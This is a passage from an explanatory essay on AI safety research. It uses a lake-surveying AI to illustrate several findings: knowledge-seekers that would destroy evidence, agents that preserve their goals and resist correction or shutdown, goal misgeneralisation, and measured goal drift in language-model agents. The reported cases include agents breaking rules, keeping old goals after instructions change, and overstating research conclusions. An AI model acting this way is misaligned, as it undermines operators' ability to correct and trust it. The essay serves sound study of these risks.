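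The agents that do use the box aren't harmless either. Ring and Orseau also consider worlds that can rewrite the agent's code, where, under simple conditions, the best reward-seeker behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. They suggest that the goal-seeker might protect itself by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, because it needs its intelligence to keep learning, but survival alone doesn't satisfy it.

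### Would it spare the lake?

Suppose the lake AI is KL-KSA, and it doesn't know whether sturgeon spawn in the north bay, whether a warm spring feeds the lake, or whether a rare mussel lives on the bottom. Each is as likely to be true as false, and the three are independent, so there are 3 bits to learn. The AI can use one probe a day. A gentle probe reveals any one of the three facts. A destructive probe, which uses explosives, reveals any two and permanently destroys the evidence about the rest.

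| Days available | Gentle probes only | Gentle first, then destructive | Destructive at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | not possible | 2 bits |
| 2 | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| 3 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |

If the AI has one day, it blows up the lake, because the explosion reveals 2 bits and a gentle probe reveals only 1. If it has two days, it uses the probe on the first day and blows up the lake on the second, which reveals all three facts.

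With three days, the AI won't start with the explosives, because it would then learn one fact fewer, but from the second day on it learns just as much with either probe. If it tossed a coin whenever the two probes were equally good, and always asked about something it didn't know yet, the lake would have a one in four chance of surviving.

An agent that values later facts even slightly less than earlier ones will blow up the lake. Aslanides and colleagues programmed their agents to value each step at 0.99 of the step before. At that rate, three gentle probes score 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701, while one gentle probe followed by the explosives scores 1 + 2 × 0.99 = 2.98. If the lake held a thousand unknown facts, the same agent, with no deadline, would probe it gently for 998 days and blow it up on the 999th, when two facts were left.

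The lake is therefore safe only while sparing it teaches the agent more than destroying it. Sparing it might always teach more if the lake kept producing new facts, but this depends on how the agent explains changes in the lake. If it thinks the number of fish varies randomly with odds it already knows, each new count teaches it nothing, like another toss of the fair coin. If it thinks the changes result from details it hasn't discovered yet, each count teaches it something. The argument that people will always be interesting has the same weakness. A civilisation could keep surprising KL-KSA forever and still teach it nothing, if the agent attributed the surprises to chance with known odds.

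The agent's choice also depends on what it could learn elsewhere. If blowing up the lake cleared the site for a telescope that yielded 10 bits a day, the agent would do it on the first day, because each day of delay would lose it 10 bits. The calculation gives no extra weight to facts about living things and no weight to keeping them alive. Designers could add a penalty for damage, but then the agent would no longer seek only information.

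The same foresight that makes the agent start with the gentle probe also gives it reasons to hold on to power. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that curiosity alone, apart from any reward, leads an idealised agent to seek situations that leave it many options. The lake AI keeps its options open by sparing the lake for a day, but it would also do so by holding on to the boat and the bank account and preventing anyone from switching it off. Hayashi and Takahashi get this result by reinterpreting a term in the definition of an existing idealised agent. The result offers an explanation of why such agents would seek power, but no evidence that a real system does.

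In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) choose starting probabilities with finite total entropy, so there is only a finite amount of information to gain. The expected gain from further exploration then falls towards zero. Their agent, Inq, spends most of its time earning rewards and explores less as there is less to learn. Knowledge-seeking agents such as KL-KSA can focus solely on exploring because they have no rewards to earn, as Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), explains. Like Bostrom's maximiser, they continue even when the expected gain is tiny.

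### Curiosity killed the cat

Inq was the first agent proven to approach the best attainable rewards in every world a computer could simulate, including random ones. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) then showed what follows from such a guarantee.

The theorem is about agents that are "asymptotically optimal". In any computable world, such an agent's expected reward eventually comes arbitrarily close to that of the best possible plan from the same position. An agent at the bottom of a pit therefore counts as optimal if no plan could do better from there. The theorem also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to almost perfect rewards forever.

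Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible to the agent. "Inaccessible" means that the agent stops getting recognisable opportunities that give it at least some fixed probability of causing the event. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome "incapacitated", because a capable agent in the real world that couldn't destroy itself if it tried would have lost much of its ability to act. A slightly weaker version of the result covers agents that become optimal only on average over time.

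The proof begins by showing that the agent must try everything. Suppose the lake AI has driven its boat over the dam five times and got nothing for it. There is a computable world that matches everything the AI has seen so far, but in which the sixth trip over the dam brings perfect rewards forever. The AI has to do well in that world too, and only a sixth trip can tell it whether it is there. After the sixth trip, the same reasoning applies to a seventh. The AI therefore has to repeat every possible plan without end, in every kind of situation that keeps coming up. (An AI that already got nearly perfect rewards could ignore these possibilities, because it would have almost nothing to gain. That is why the theorem rules out heaven.)

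If each trip has at least a 1% chance of destroying the AI, it has at most a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and at most about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. If the trips never end, it is certain to be destroyed. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he could never be sure.

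The theorem applies to any event, including the death of every fish in the lake. An asymptotically optimal AI would eventually kill all the fish or lose the ability to.

This is consistent with the proof that KL-KSA avoids traps. KL-KSA compares plans by everything it expects to learn, so it can decide that a trip over the dam isn't worth the risk of never learning again. Inq explores the way KL-KSA does, but it considers expeditions of every length, including a single step, and a one-step expedition takes no account of what the agent loses afterwards. At the lake, Inq's best one-day expedition is to use the explosives, which offer 2 bits rather than 1. Planning only one day ahead removes the foresight that protected the lake on the first day.

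How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether anyone needs the guarantee. The reward-maximising AIXI doesn't meet it and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example with a simplified agent of the same kind. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing at first, but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. At the beginning, trying the second action once is worth 0.5875 on average, against 0.5 for never trying it. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it puts the probability that the action will never give a reward at 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries it again. It may miss a large reward, but it survives. The researchers consider this reasonable and treat their theorem as a reason to stop requiring optimality in every world.

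Cohen and colleagues propose a more modest standard and an agent, Mentee, that meets it. Mentee leaves exploring to a mentor, who could be a person. It assigns probabilities to the worlds it might be in and to the ways the mentor might choose actions. The more it expects to learn from the mentor's choices, the more likely it is to hand over control. When it keeps control, it takes whatever action it expects to earn the most reward. The researchers prove that the probability of handing over control approaches zero, and that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that Mentee's list of possible mentors includes the real one, and that the agent doesn't keep becoming more farsighted.

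Mentee was tested in mazes of 100 squares. Each square had a one-in-five chance of containing a trap, which gave a reward of −30 at every step after an agent entered it. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than Inq, two other asymptotically optimal agents, and the mentor itself. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of its steps, while Inq and the other two agents explored until they fell into a trap.

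At the lake, a biologist could be the mentor, and no biologist would choose the explosives. But Mentee is safe only while it is exploring. It could still cause a disaster by accident when it chooses its own actions, and Cohen and colleagues say they can't guarantee its overall safety. The method also needs a mentor who avoids the dangers that matter, and such a mentor might be hard to find for a system that knows more than any biologist. Mentee is also no longer a knowledge-seeker. It uses information gain only to decide when to ask for help, so what happens to the fish depends on its rewards and on the biologist.

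### From ideal agents to trained ones

Nobody can run these agents in full. Leike and Hutter proved that a program could approach the choices of a nearly perfect knowledge-seeker by running longer and longer, but nobody could know when its answers had become right. Aslanides and colleagues calculated that even a maze of 36 squares, each either open or a wall, has about 70 billion possible layouts, too many to list in a computer's memory. They therefore gave their agents simplified descriptions of the possible mazes, and the choice of description strongly affected how much the agents explored. If designers had to do the same for a real lake, the lake's safety would depend partly on which possible lakes they had thought to describe.

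The standard models also place the agent's mind outside its world, where nothing can damage or alter it. Ring and Orseau's work is one of the exceptions. In the interview, Orseau said that the standard approach works only as long as an agent's brain is unbreakable. The simplest models leave out the fact that a real system runs on a computer that people can switch off.

These results therefore apply to a real system only if it has information as its final goal and plans well enough to pursue it. For such a system, the lake calculation gives a reason to expect damage whenever causing it would yield more information, and the mathematics gives no reason to think that more intelligence would change that. The mathematics can't show whether training produces such a system.

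Still, some trained programs behave in ways that match the theory. The programs in the maze with the television had the same weakness as Shannon-KSA. Burda and colleagues also trained programs on old video games with curiosity as their only reward. In a brick-breaking game, running out of lives returned the program to the opening screen, which it had seen many times and could easily predict, so it learned to stay alive although nobody had rewarded it for surviving.

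Two curious programs also played Pong against each other. Their rallies grew so long that the emulator, the software that imitates the old game console, could no longer handle them. It began to cycle through background colours at random and stopped responding to the programs' moves, so they had no way to stop the changing colours.

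## Whether the goal stays the same

The agents in the mathematical models seek information forever because theorists gave them that goal and no way to lose it. A real AI built to find things out might be pursuing something else after a year of work, or it might still seek knowledge but no longer follow the rules that made it safe. A goal can change in three ways without the agent deciding to change it, which counts against a well-known argument that a capable agent's goal would hardly change at all.

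### Why an agent would guard its goal

Omohundro argued that the chess robot would resist an attempt to change its goal so that it also played checkers. The change would make it play less chess, and chess is all it cares about when it decides whether to resist. Another of his examples is an agent that loves books. If an arsonist changed its goal to burning them, its future self would work against everything it now values, so it has a strong reason to keep the arsonist away from its code. Omohundro expected almost all advanced systems to protect their goals in this way.

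*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the argument. In its model, every action both affects the world and sets the agent's goal for the next step. The agent usually leaves its goal unchanged, and whether it ever changes the goal depends on how it values the future.

Suppose the lake AI scores each day from 0 to 1 by how much it learns, and expects to average 0.6, or 6 points over the next ten days. It then finds a command that would replace its scoring rule with one that gives every day a 1. If the AI scores future days by whichever rule will be in force then, it expects 10 points from the swap, so it makes the swap and has no further reason to leave the dock. If it scores them by its present rule, it predicts that the swap would lead to ten days without learning, worth 0 points, and leaves the rule alone. A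 third version scores by its present rule but doesn't predict that the swap would change its own behaviour. It expects 6 points either way, so it has no reason to avoid the swap.

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent's ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of the modification and judges them by its current goal. This strengthens a result by Bill Hibbard, who proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a similar agent would not choose to modify its goal. The framework Everitt and colleagues used can include knowledge-seeking agents, so an ideal knowledge-seeker that judges the future by its current goal would keep seeking knowledge.

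Omohundro allowed a few exceptions, one of which he credits to Carl Schulman. An agent in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and let its rivals see this, to deter them. An agent might also accept a new goal under duress. A bankrupt system could take payment for promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated one could accept a partly altered goal to avoid destruction.

These arguments cover only changes that an agent foresees and can refuse. The proofs also rely on the earlier premise about maximising, since they assume an agent that has an explicit goal and picks the best plan for it. A goal can change for other reasons while the agent is learning about the world, while its developers are still training it, or during a long task.

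### What learning does to the terms of a goal

Suppose the authority tells the lake AI to learn all it can without harming the native trout. The AI sequences the DNA of a few thousand fish and finds that the "native trout" are a continuous blend of two old stocks and a hatchery strain. Its improved model of the lake describes fish by their genes and family lines, with no category for native trout. The AI still accepts the instruction, but it can no longer tell which fish the instruction protects.

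de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. (An ontology is the set of things that an agent's model says exist.) De Blanc's example is an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and it has to work out afresh what it was supposed to keep constant.

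De Blanc also tried a remedy on a toy case. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. De Blanc's program looked for a two-way translation between the old and new models that would make each model's translated predictions match the other's as closely as possible. The best translation in ten runs matched the old right-hand end with the new one, as most people would expect.

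The match was less exact in the middle of the corridor, where the program matched the new central location about half with the old second location and half with the old third. If the goal had been to stand in the second location, the agent would now value the new central location about half as much as the correct one. A middle location that was translated and then translated back came out as itself only about 85% of the time. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc and said that it wouldn't be practical for large models.

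An open-ended learner is more exposed to this problem than other systems. An agent that never changes its model never has to translate its goal, but de Blanc argues that such an agent isn't very powerful. The lake AI's job is to improve its model, so it has to translate its goal repeatedly from one model to the next, and each translation can lose part of the goal. Its designers may also become unable to help, because they understood the first model well enough to define harm in it but may not understand the tenth.

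A goal stated purely in terms of observations avoids the difficulty, because an agent's observations keep the same form however its theories change. De Blanc gives AIXI's rewards as the example but finds them unsatisfactory, because a reward is only a stand-in for the changes that people care about. Information gain also largely avoids the difficulty, since it depends on probabilities and observations and doesn't refer to trout. The part of the authority's instruction about learning could therefore stay the same through every change of theory, but the part about the trout would have to be translated correctly each time, as would a clause about people.

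It isn't clear how serious this is in practice. Humans go through such crises too, as de Blanc points out, and mostly cope. For example, people kept using tables as before after learning that they are almost entirely empty space. Under Omohundro's argument, the agent has a motive to translate its goal faithfully, but the argument doesn't determine what counts as faithful when the old terms no longer refer to anything. None of the experiments described below tests for this kind of change.

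### The wrong goal from the start

Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, has a classic experiment. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The program got its reward only for touching the coin, which was always at the far right of the training levels, next to a wall. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the program ran skilfully to the far right and generally ignored the coin.

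The agent kept all its abilities but used them for a different goal. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same rewards, and "go right" was apparently easier to learn. A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), measured how little the coin mattered. An agent trained this way picked up 59% of randomly placed coins and a baseline agent picked up 55.5%, since many coins happen to lie on the way.

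In Keys and Chests, another experiment by Langosco's group, a program wandered through a maze, collected keys, and got a reward for each chest it opened. Each opening used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. The researchers then tested the program with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. It had learned to value keys as an end rather than a means of opening chests. The lake AI could come to value samples instead of answers in the same way.

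These programs were tiny by present standards, and a surprisingly small change to their training fixed the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the results. When Shah's group repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), scattering the coin over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the program to find it anywhere. But the researchers knew they had to separate the coin from the right-hand end of the level. Someone who trains a research agent on millions of tasks doesn't have a list of all the patterns that happened to go together with reward.

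Omohundro's argument implies that a capable enough system would protect whichever goal training had given it. With goal misgeneralisation, that goal is not the one the developers intended, and the system would treat their correction as an attempt to damage the goal.

### When a step becomes the purpose

The remaining possibility is that a system starts with the right goal but a subgoal replaces it. For systems that look for answers, the subgoal is usually more searching. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common failure in agents that have to combine several pieces of evidence to answer a question. The agent already has the key information on one topic but keeps searching that topic, even though each search is reasonable on its own.

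Research agents can also drift to a different question. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sets out to study the theoretical limits of reasoning in language models and gradually ends up comparing ways of phrasing prompts. *Argus* (2026), which presents a system for long research projects, predicts that an agent that drifts will move towards whatever it can finish.

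Good researchers also change their questions, however, which makes drift hard to define for a system that seeks knowledge. If the lake AI sets out to learn why the trout are dying and discovers that they are migrating, it should drop the original question. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* proposes flagging when the agent's current question has moved too far from the original, then asking whether evidence has shown that the original was badly posed. If the new question merely matches what the agent was already doing, the change counts as drift.

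*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes commitment drift from binding drift. In commitment drift, the intention disappears from the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the intention is still there, but the model no longer connects it with the right object. For example, an AI monitoring a lake might lose its goal of warning swimmers through commitment drift, or send the warning about the wrong beach because of binding drift. Better reminders would help with commitment drift but might do nothing for binding drift.

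### The simulated fund

Arike and colleagues, who warned about intrinsification, also built a test for early signs of it. They had language models manage an imaginary investment fund and gave each a goal in its system prompt, such as keeping down the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the agent checked prices and bought or sold shares. News stories and emails then pushed it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ordering it to change. If the agent shifted towards that goal, it got messages praising the change.

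The main drift score compares two runs. If an agent put 80% of its budget into suitable shares without pressure and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A score of 0 means no drift and 1 is the maximum. A second score, for inaction, measures the agent's failure to sell unsuitable shares it already held. Arike's group ran each test 20 times with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini.

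When the prompt only stated the goal, all four models drifted over 30 quarters. Agents told to cut emissions had drift scores between 0.25 and 0.37, and agents told to pursue profit had scores between 0.51 and 0.93. The more capable models didn't reliably drift less, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9 with the profit goal. The emails that caused the most drift appealed to something the models had learned in training, for instance by arguing that a change would help pensioners. But nearly all the drift disappeared when the prompt told the agent that the stated goal was its only one.

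The harder test was closer to intrinsification. The researchers told the agent to pursue profit for a while as a means of cutting emissions later, and to switch back once the fund reached a certain size. The profit phase lasted up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Every model drifted more after a longer profit phase, though by very different amounts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet put its new money into the right shares in all 240 runs and was only slightly slow to sell the old ones, keeping almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, even without any emails. The researchers also combined long profit phases with pressure and then asked the agents what their goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong goal, while GPT-4o mini usually did.

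Distance from the instruction alone did not cause the drift. When Arike's group replaced the whole profit phase with a single token repeated to the same length, most models drifted much less. The group then kept the messages to the agent but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. The more of these replies the text contained, the worse the agents did afterwards, and the models that had drifted most before tended to decline most. This suggests that the agents were continuing the pattern of their own past behaviour, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant, and Arike's group treats the evidence as only suggestive.

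Pattern-matching would be a much more ordinary fault than the one the theory describes. An agent that keeps buying oil shares because its last 64 entries were about buying them hasn't necessarily come to value profit. The failure to sell old shares fits this explanation particularly well, since inertia is enough to produce it. GPT-4o mini's answers about its own goal are the best evidence that something more had changed, though a model that copies patterns would also do so when stating its goal.

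### Taking over from a weaker agent

Newer models do much better on the original test. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Achyutha Menon and colleagues repeated the fund test with models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. The models' goal was profit, but they received emails urging them to care about the environment. Over 30 quarters, all the newer models kept to the goal apart from small fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, drifted.

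The researchers then let the newer models take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters. Each received the same instruction as before and the record of GPT-4o mini's trades. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. Versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before acting typically identified the right goal but had trouble acting on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

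A goal-switching version was harder still. GPT-4o mini pursued low emissions as a temporary goal for 32 quarters, then should have returned to pursuing profit for the next ten. When the newer models took over, most correctly identified profit as the current goal and invested new money accordingly, but they didn't sell the environmental shares already in the fund. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reduced its drift to zero within ten quarters, making it the only model to resist drift in every version of the fund.

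Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency room, in case the fund was a peculiar setting. The agent had to put patients with insurance ahead of those without, while messages and patient deaths created pressure to treat the sickest first. Critical patients had a 20% chance of dying at each step. Most models kept to the insurance rule, and after taking over from GPT-4o mini they recovered better than in the fund. Only Qwen3-235B still departed notably from the rule after taking over under pressure, and it and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to recover fully in the goal-switching version. The researchers think the models may have done better here because sorting a queue is simpler than running a portfolio.

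The emergency room example also shows that a change can count as drift without being bad. An agent that gave up the insurance rule and saved the dying patient would get a poor score. A model would look unstable on this measure whether it had learned to care about patients or forgotten its instructions.

These are small experiments. Menon's group ran each fund test ten times and each emergency-room test five times. All the takeovers under pressure in the fund started from a single run by GPT-4o mini. Some of the measured drift was probably misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered perfectly only when the prompt specified that the budget included shares the fund already owned.

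### Coding and research agents

Since then, researchers have tested drift in more realistic tasks. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents 12 programming requests in a row together with a standing rule, such as to favour speed over repeated security checks. Comments in the code contained arguments against the rule. When the rule favoured speed, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking it to breaking it in every run by the ninth request. The model hardly drifted when the rule favoured security and the comments contained arguments for speed.

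GPT-5 mini had been one of the steadiest models in the fund. The difference seems to lie in what the pressure appealed to, which agrees with what Arike's group had noticed about their emails. Models give way most easily to pressure towards what their training has taught them to value. For GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, this included privacy and security, while Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy and stopped anonymising user records. Saebo and colleagues tested three models with ten runs per condition.

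When nobody pushes against the goal, recent models can stay on task for a very long time. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), agents built browser games from only a written specification and reference pictures, making about a thousand model calls per game. For three of the agents, the researchers sampled actions from every quarter of each run, and a language model judged that 96% to 100% of them still served the task. On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its own plan in almost 9% of its late actions. The researchers count this as adaptation, because every sampled action still served the goal and nearly all the extra work came from features added to the task with approval.

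The few real violations were about method. An agent would start coding, for instance, when its instructions were only to plan.

Research agents showed the same fault more strongly. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 to spend on model use. Both agents worked on their question to the end, but they ignored the length limits, and they acknowledged the rules on how long to spend exploring and then broke them. Kirgis's group attributes this to how agents compress older text when it no longer fits into the model's input. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes the same compression as a way an agent can silently lose its constraints.

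One of the two agents also changed its goal. It had been looking for a certain kind of detector, and when its early attempts failed, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. The expert who reviewed the paper called the step from a few experiments to that conclusion a huge leap. By the test in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, this was drift, because the new claim fit the agent's earlier work better than it fit the evidence. This was partly due to the set-up, which required the agent to hand in a paper and gave it no option to give up.

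This drift is the opposite of the one theorists fear. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, it used the whole budget in just over two days, but the work had most of the same faults. These agents settled for an easier question rather than becoming obsessed with gathering information or computing power.

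The 2026 experiments agree more than they first appear to. Recent agents mostly keep pursuing their main task, even over days, but lose the rules for how to do it. The lake would be safer if the reverse were true, because an agent would keep the goal of learning about the lake but could lose the rule against using poison.

### An instruction and a goal

Most of these tests measure whether an agent keeps to an instruction in its prompt, but the argument about dangerous AI depends on a lasting change in what the system pursues. Arike's group states explicitly that they tested goals given in prompts, not goals a model might have acquired in training.

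Drift within a session has a different remedy from a change in the system's goal. In the fund, the model stayed the same and only the text in front of it grew, so a fresh session with the same prompt would have restored the original agent. A firmer sentence in the prompt prevented most of the drift under pressure. If a system had come to value computing power for its own sake, a new session would not fix that, and the system might treat the firmer sentence as an obstacle. *ContextEcho* (2026) found that even leading models can lose their usual assistant's manner after long coding sessions. That change of persona also happens within a session, and it isn't evidence about the model's goals.

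Agents that can rewrite their own instructions, memory or tools come closer to goal drift, because their changes outlast the session. In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) gave such agents ordinary personal-assistant tasks, let them update themselves from feedback, and then tested them on new tasks with the updating switched off. One agent had made a tool that removed private details only when asked to, when it should have done so by default. The update was useful for the earlier task but unsafe in the later one.

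In the final tests, agents that had updated themselves failed on safety 316 times out of 720, while otherwise identical agents without the updates never failed. Those figures greatly overstate the problem, because Das and colleagues had searched for task sequences that would produce this result, and they acknowledge that the sequences aren't representative. Across all the tasks they tried during the search, the updated agents failed in 32% of attempts and the others in 24%. That smaller difference is still clearly more than chance, and it arose without anyone attacking the agents.

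Even here, the agents were still trying to be useful assistants and hadn't acquired a new purpose, but they applied some habits too widely. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) hypothesizes that this could go further. An agent that keeps rewarding itself for finishing tasks could come to care more and more about finishing and less about the safety rules it started with.

The program that hoarded keys is still the closest experimental case of a means becoming a lasting end, and it developed that tendency in training, not during a task. The good results from newer models show that companies have become better at making agents follow the prompt, which lowers the risk from forgotten instructions. But they provide very little evidence about whether training has given a model some goal of its own, since a model with such a goal could follow the prompt just as well for as long as the two agreed.

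### The risk of a firm goal

Making goals as stable as possible would guard against drift, but it would also protect bad goals. If the lake AI had learned to value samples instead of answers, the authority would want to change its goal, and a system like those Omohundro described would refuse. The lake AI did not rewrite its own scoring rule because it judged every future by its present goal. For the same reason, it would have reason to stop the authority from rewriting the rule. Omohundro's exceptions do little to solve this problem, because his systems accept a new goal only when refusing would be worse for the old one.

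*Inherited Goal Drift* raises the related worry that as agents get better at holding on to a goal, people lose some of their protection against deception. A deceptive system would have to keep its hidden aim over a long period, and today's agents are partly safe because they are bad at that. Agents that resist drift may also be less corrigible, meaning less willing to let people correct them or switch them off.

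In one test from the same experiments, each model ran the fund for 15 quarters with the goal of profit, and the researchers then changed the system prompt to ask for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. They were probably following the pattern of their earlier trades rather than defending a goal, since a version of Claude that reasoned at length made the switch. Either way, the operator has an agent that keeps pursuing the old goal after its instructions change.

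GPT-5.1 ignored the emails that argued for a different goal but changed course at once when the system prompt changed, as an operator would want. So a model can hold to its goal and still accept correction, at least in a simulation with two goals and clear instructions. One explanation is that GPT-5.1's constant goal was to follow its system prompt, and profit and emissions were two tasks under it. The experiment didn't test whether the model would accept a change to the goal of following its system prompt.

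## Whether the search for knowledge can be given limits

A system that keeps its goal for years can still do harm if it has no stopping point. The lake authority might try to avoid this by asking the lake AI only whether the water at the beach is safe today, instead of telling it to "learn all you can". That question has a yes-or-no answer, but Bostrom argued that even a system with such a small task could go on working forever. Other researchers have proposed ways to make such a system stop, or to keep it from using destructive methods while it works.

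### Always a little surer

In a footnote to the 2012 paper on instrumental convergence, Bostrom imagines an agent whose only final goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specifications, since even a tiny gain in certainty is worth having when the resources have no other use. The goal therefore limits how many paperclips the agent makes but not how much it checks them. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book, gives the same argument with ten paperclips.

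Suppose the lake AI is 99% certain that the water is safe. It scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so answering "safe" has an expected score of 0.99. It can also order a batch of laboratory tests, each of which is right nine times out of ten, and the price of the tests doesn't affect the score. A single test wouldn't raise its expected score, because even after an "unsafe" result the AI would still think the water was 92% likely to be safe and would give the same answer. Three tests would raise it, because three "unsafe" results would change the answer.

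| Tests ordered | Expected score, tests free | Expected score, each test costs 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9900 | 0.9900 |
| 3 | 0.9963 | 0.9933 |
| 5 | 0.9987 | 0.9937 |
| 7 | 0.9996 | 0.9926 |

If ordering tests doesn't lower the AI's score, seven tests score higher than five and nine score higher than seven, but the score never quite reaches 1, so the AI keeps ordering tests while the parent waits on the beach. If each test lowers the score by 0.001, the AI orders five and then answers.

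As with the simulated currents, diminishing returns stop the AI only if continuing lowers its score. Bostrom includes this condition in his footnote, where he writes that the agent could seek resources without limit "if there were no relevant cost". To set the right limit, the score would have to include every expense and harm that matters, and designers are more likely to remember what a test costs to run than to count the fish it kills.

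Today's agents have a cruder form of the problem. They repeat actions when they aren't sure the first attempt worked. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a study by Li, who put leading agents in situations where an action's outcome was still pending or the same request had arrived twice. The agents repeated the action in 56% to 74% of these episodes.

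### Budgets

The simplest limit is a fixed amount of time, money and computing. The authority could give the lake AI until noon and $200. *Superintelligence 12* notes that short time horizons make investing in infrastructure less worthwhile. An AI that has to answer by noon has no use for a computer that won't be finished until March.

The deadline works best as part of the goal, so that an answer after noon scores nothing. If the authority instead switches the AI off at noon, a maximiser would have a reason to resist. "As soon as possible" doesn't work as a deadline, because checking the answer is still worth something after the AI has delivered it.

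A budget limits how much an AI does but not which actions it takes, so it doesn't rule out poison, which takes few resources and little time. A tight deadline can make things worse, as in the earlier calculation, where the knowledge-seeker used explosives immediately only when it had a single day.

Computing budgets are also hard to enforce. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that an agent can save the results of one run and use them in the next, that many copies can work on the same problem at once, and that some agents may keep learning while they work. Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. In the simplest version, if experience has shown that sequences of up to nine actions carry very little risk, regulators would allow ten.

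This assumes that developers have already removed every action that is harmful by itself, which Osogami thinks people can do easily. That is plausible for an agent with a few simple tools. But at the lake, emptying a barrel into the bay is a single action, and it may take an expert to know which barrels are harmless.

### Good enough

The authority could also tell the AI to accept any answer that is at least 99% likely to be right. It would then answer the parent at once. This avoids Bostrom's problem as long as the threshold applies to the AI's own estimate, which it doesn't need to verify. An AI that tried to maximise its chance of having met the threshold would go on checking. The AI might also go on working if it couldn't reach the threshold, as some language-model agents have done on impossible tasks.

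A threshold also leaves open which acceptable plan the AI picks, and in the fish count, poisoning the bay would meet the threshold. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a system called a quantiliser, which has a safer way of choosing.

A quantiliser starts with a list of possible actions, each with a probability, such as the chance that a person would take it. It sorts the actions by expected score, keeps the best ones until their probabilities add up to some fraction q, and picks one of those at random, weighted by probability. Suppose the list contains biologists' possible plans for counting fish, and one plan in 10,000 uses poison. Poison gives the most accurate count, so a maximiser always chooses it. A quantiliser that keeps the top 10% chooses it one time in 1,000, and one that keeps the top 1% chooses it one time in 100.

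No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was on the original list, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what it would be if the AI copied the biologists. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's work, adds that quantilising gives the best results of any method with this guarantee.

A similar method protects against bad instruments. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), an agent picks at random among all the states that appear to give a high reward, and does well if only a few of those readings are corrupt. Suppose a hundred ways of surveying the lake seem to give excellent results, and one seems best only because its sonar counts bubbles as fish. A maximiser always picks the faulty sonar, while an agent that picks at random chooses it one time in a hundred.

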